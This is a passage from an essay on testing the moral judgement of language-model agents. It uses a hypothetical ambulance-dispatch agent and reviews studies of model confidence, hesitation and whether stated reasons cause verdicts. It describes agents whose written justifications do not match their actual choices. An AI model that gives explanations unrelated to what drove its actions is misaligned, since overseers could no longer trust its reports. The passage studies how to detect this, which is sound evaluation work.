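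A model can therefore rank principles consistently even though nobody chose the ranking. Buyl and colleagues point to Anthropic's early account of training a model on a written constitution, in which the model used one principle at a time to revise or compare answers. The account gave no rule for which principle should take priority when two conflict. If a dispatch agent puts severity before the queue because of how its training happened to go, it has the same defect as the liver formula whose distance penalty somebody picked without a reason.

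### What evenly spread probabilities show

A model's probabilities may not reliably measure how hard a case is for it. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) tested 28 models and found that most gave common-sense answers in clear cases and were highly uncertain in ambiguous ones. This pattern suggests that probabilities reflect difficulty, but most of the models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered confidently in both kinds of case.

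The later results from Kwon and colleagues suggest that the probabilities depend more on the model than on the case. They wrote 1,000 scenarios for each of nine moral contrasts, such as more lives against fewer, young against old, and swerving against staying on course. They measured confidence as the square of the gap between the two probabilities, so a split of 60 to 40 scores 0.04 and a split of 95 to 5 scores 0.81. Confidence varied much more between models than between contrasts. Most of Google's Gemma models were confident about nearly everything, while Meta's Llama models tended to be unconfident about everything.

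In the Moral Machine, a large online survey about such crashes, people strongly favoured saving more lives but were much less settled about whether the car should swerve. Most of the models, by contrast, had similar confidence on both questions. If the town told its agent to call a human dispatcher whenever the probabilities were close, the number of calls might depend mainly on which company's model it had bought.

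Kwon and colleagues then added noise by randomly switching off 5 or 10 per cent of the connections through which a model relates words to one another (dropout). At 10 per cent, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to the preferences in the survey, and seven moved further away. The researchers credit this to reduced overconfidence, but their measurements fit that explanation poorly, because average uncertainty within each scenario hardly changed. Verdicts did vary more across scenarios, so the noise may have weakened a habit of choosing the same label without making the models more hesitant. For example, a model might give "Case 1" a probability of 0.9 in two scenarios before the noise, then 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other after it. The model is as confident about each scenario as before, but it no longer gives both the same label.

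Models still differ from people when they are given a way to express indecision. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), people who had to allocate a scarce organ often declined to decide when the considerations were closely balanced. Models did so less, even when the question offered them that option, although one version of Claude 3.5 used it more than the others. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) compared models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas and found that the models matched human judgements where most people agreed, but much less closely where people were divided.

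Even if a model's probabilities did track human hesitation, they would not show what kind of hard case it had met. Wang argues that uncertainty, equality and incommensurability can all spread the probabilities evenly. In a small-improvement test, an agent that splits evenly between Ito and Bell might still do so when Ito's call moves from 9:00 to 8:59. Incommensurability would produce this result, but so would uncertainty about whose claim is stronger, or ignoring the times altogether. Moving Ito's call to 7:00 could identify an agent that ignores the times, but no experiment of this kind can distinguish incommensurability from uncertainty.

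Engineers might instead train a model to predict which choices people find incommensurable. Wang accepts that this is possible in theory but doubts that it would work. Records of what people chose don't show which choices they found incommensurable, and most people couldn't reliably identify those choices in a survey. A small group of trained philosophers could, but they wouldn't represent the public. Even a model that predicted the labels correctly would only be predicting what people say about a choice, which Wang distinguishes from deliberating about it.

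### Whether the stated reasons caused the verdict

An agent could pass the first two tests and still give reasons that had nothing to do with its verdict. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral abilities of language models. All but one asked for verdicts, and 52 compared the answers with a reference such as the opinions of crowd workers. Only 28 checked whether verdicts were consistent across similar cases or repeated questions. Thirty-three asked the models to justify their verdicts, and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. None tested whether the models reached their verdicts for the reasons they gave. The search ended in July 2025, and the number of papers had been doubling about every 14 months, so someone may have tested this since.

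Better scores for reasoning do not fill this gap. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) presents a benchmark that judges how a model reasons about a moral problem instead of whether it reaches a set answer. Philosophers wrote detailed criteria for each case, and according to Lazar the best models scored 60 to 70 per cent. He and Menghang Zhu thought these scores were hard to interpret because no person had done the same task. When they had models write the criteria, as the philosophers had, the scores rose as high as 89 per cent. Lazar concludes that models can now reason about a single written case roughly as well as experts, but he also observes that they can easily justify either side. A good justification is therefore weak evidence of where a model's verdict came from.

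Each token a model writes depends only on the text before it, so an explanation that follows a verdict cannot have caused it, although the same facts may have influenced both. In the tests by Kwon and colleagues, the model wrote its verdict first, so no written reasoning could have affected it. Reasoning written before a verdict could have caused it, but the model might have named Bell whatever reasoning it had written.

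A tester can check this by editing the reasoning. Suppose the agent writes, "Bell's breathing is getting worse", before giving its verdict. The tester changes "worse" to "better" and lets the agent continue. If it chooses Bell just as often as before, the sentence had little effect on the choice. If it switches to Ito, the sentence did affect the choice, though the order of the notes may also have affected it without appearing in the reasoning. Such methods already exist for written reasoning in general, and Snoswell and colleagues want researchers to use them in moral tests.

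The tester can also change the notes. If the agent says it chose Bell for his breathing, it should stop choosing him when the notes describe normal breathing and only a sore knee. It should also stop when the notes record only that he was short of breath last year. An agent that still chooses him in the second case is probably reacting to the words "short of breath". If so, its explanation sounds right in the original case only because the words and the danger occur together there.

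### Whether a language model chooses at all

Wang thinks many studies of models' decisions go wrong before the testing starts. When someone asks a language model to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona, the model plays the part of a decision-maker by predicting what text comes next. It has no wish to enjoy the seafood or save money, and it is hard to show that its internal processing weighs those considerations. The user may follow its advice, but on Wang's view it is unclear in what sense the model has made a choice. He says the same of models that act through tools, because they work the same way underneath, so his own examples are car planners and organ allocation rules.

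If he is right, asking whether a model answers from reasons is partly misplaced, because nothing in the model is deciding. The obvious reply is that an agent with tools does more than describe a decision. If the dispatch agent writes a command and the town's software carries it out, the ambulance goes to Bell and Ito waits. The options are real, and the agent's output selects one of them. The agent selects by predicting text, much as a car's planner selects a path by adding up penalties.

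Wang could answer that the planner optimises over real options and stated objectives, while the model only continues a text about them. But the planner has no wish to arrive safely either. Engineers gave it its objectives as weights, and the town gives the dispatch agent its objectives in words. Anyone can read the planner's weights, whereas nobody knows exactly how the model turns the town's words into a command. This makes the agent's choice harder to explain and defend, but Bell can still ask for a defence. Wang allows that the growing use of such agents is a reason to take studies of models as decision-makers seriously, though he adds that none of these studies has shown a model identifying incommensurable options.

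His objection casts more doubt on the evidence about the agents than on the agents themselves. A model's written answer to a dilemma may not predict what it does when its words have effects. Lazar distinguishes the ability to recognise and understand reasons from the disposition to act on them, and says his laboratory has mostly studied the ability. Snoswell and colleagues go further, saying that models understand moral concepts far better than they act on them. Only two of the 69 papers in their survey placed models in interactive scenarios, and almost all the others presented cases in which somebody had already picked out the morally relevant facts.

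So the town would need to test its agent in a simulated control room, with full recordings of calls, background noise and a working dispatch command. The testers should apply the same changes of order, wording and fact, and record the agent's commands as well as its explanations. The town has to answer for the command if the agent writes that Ito and Bell have equally strong claims but sends help to the second caller every time.
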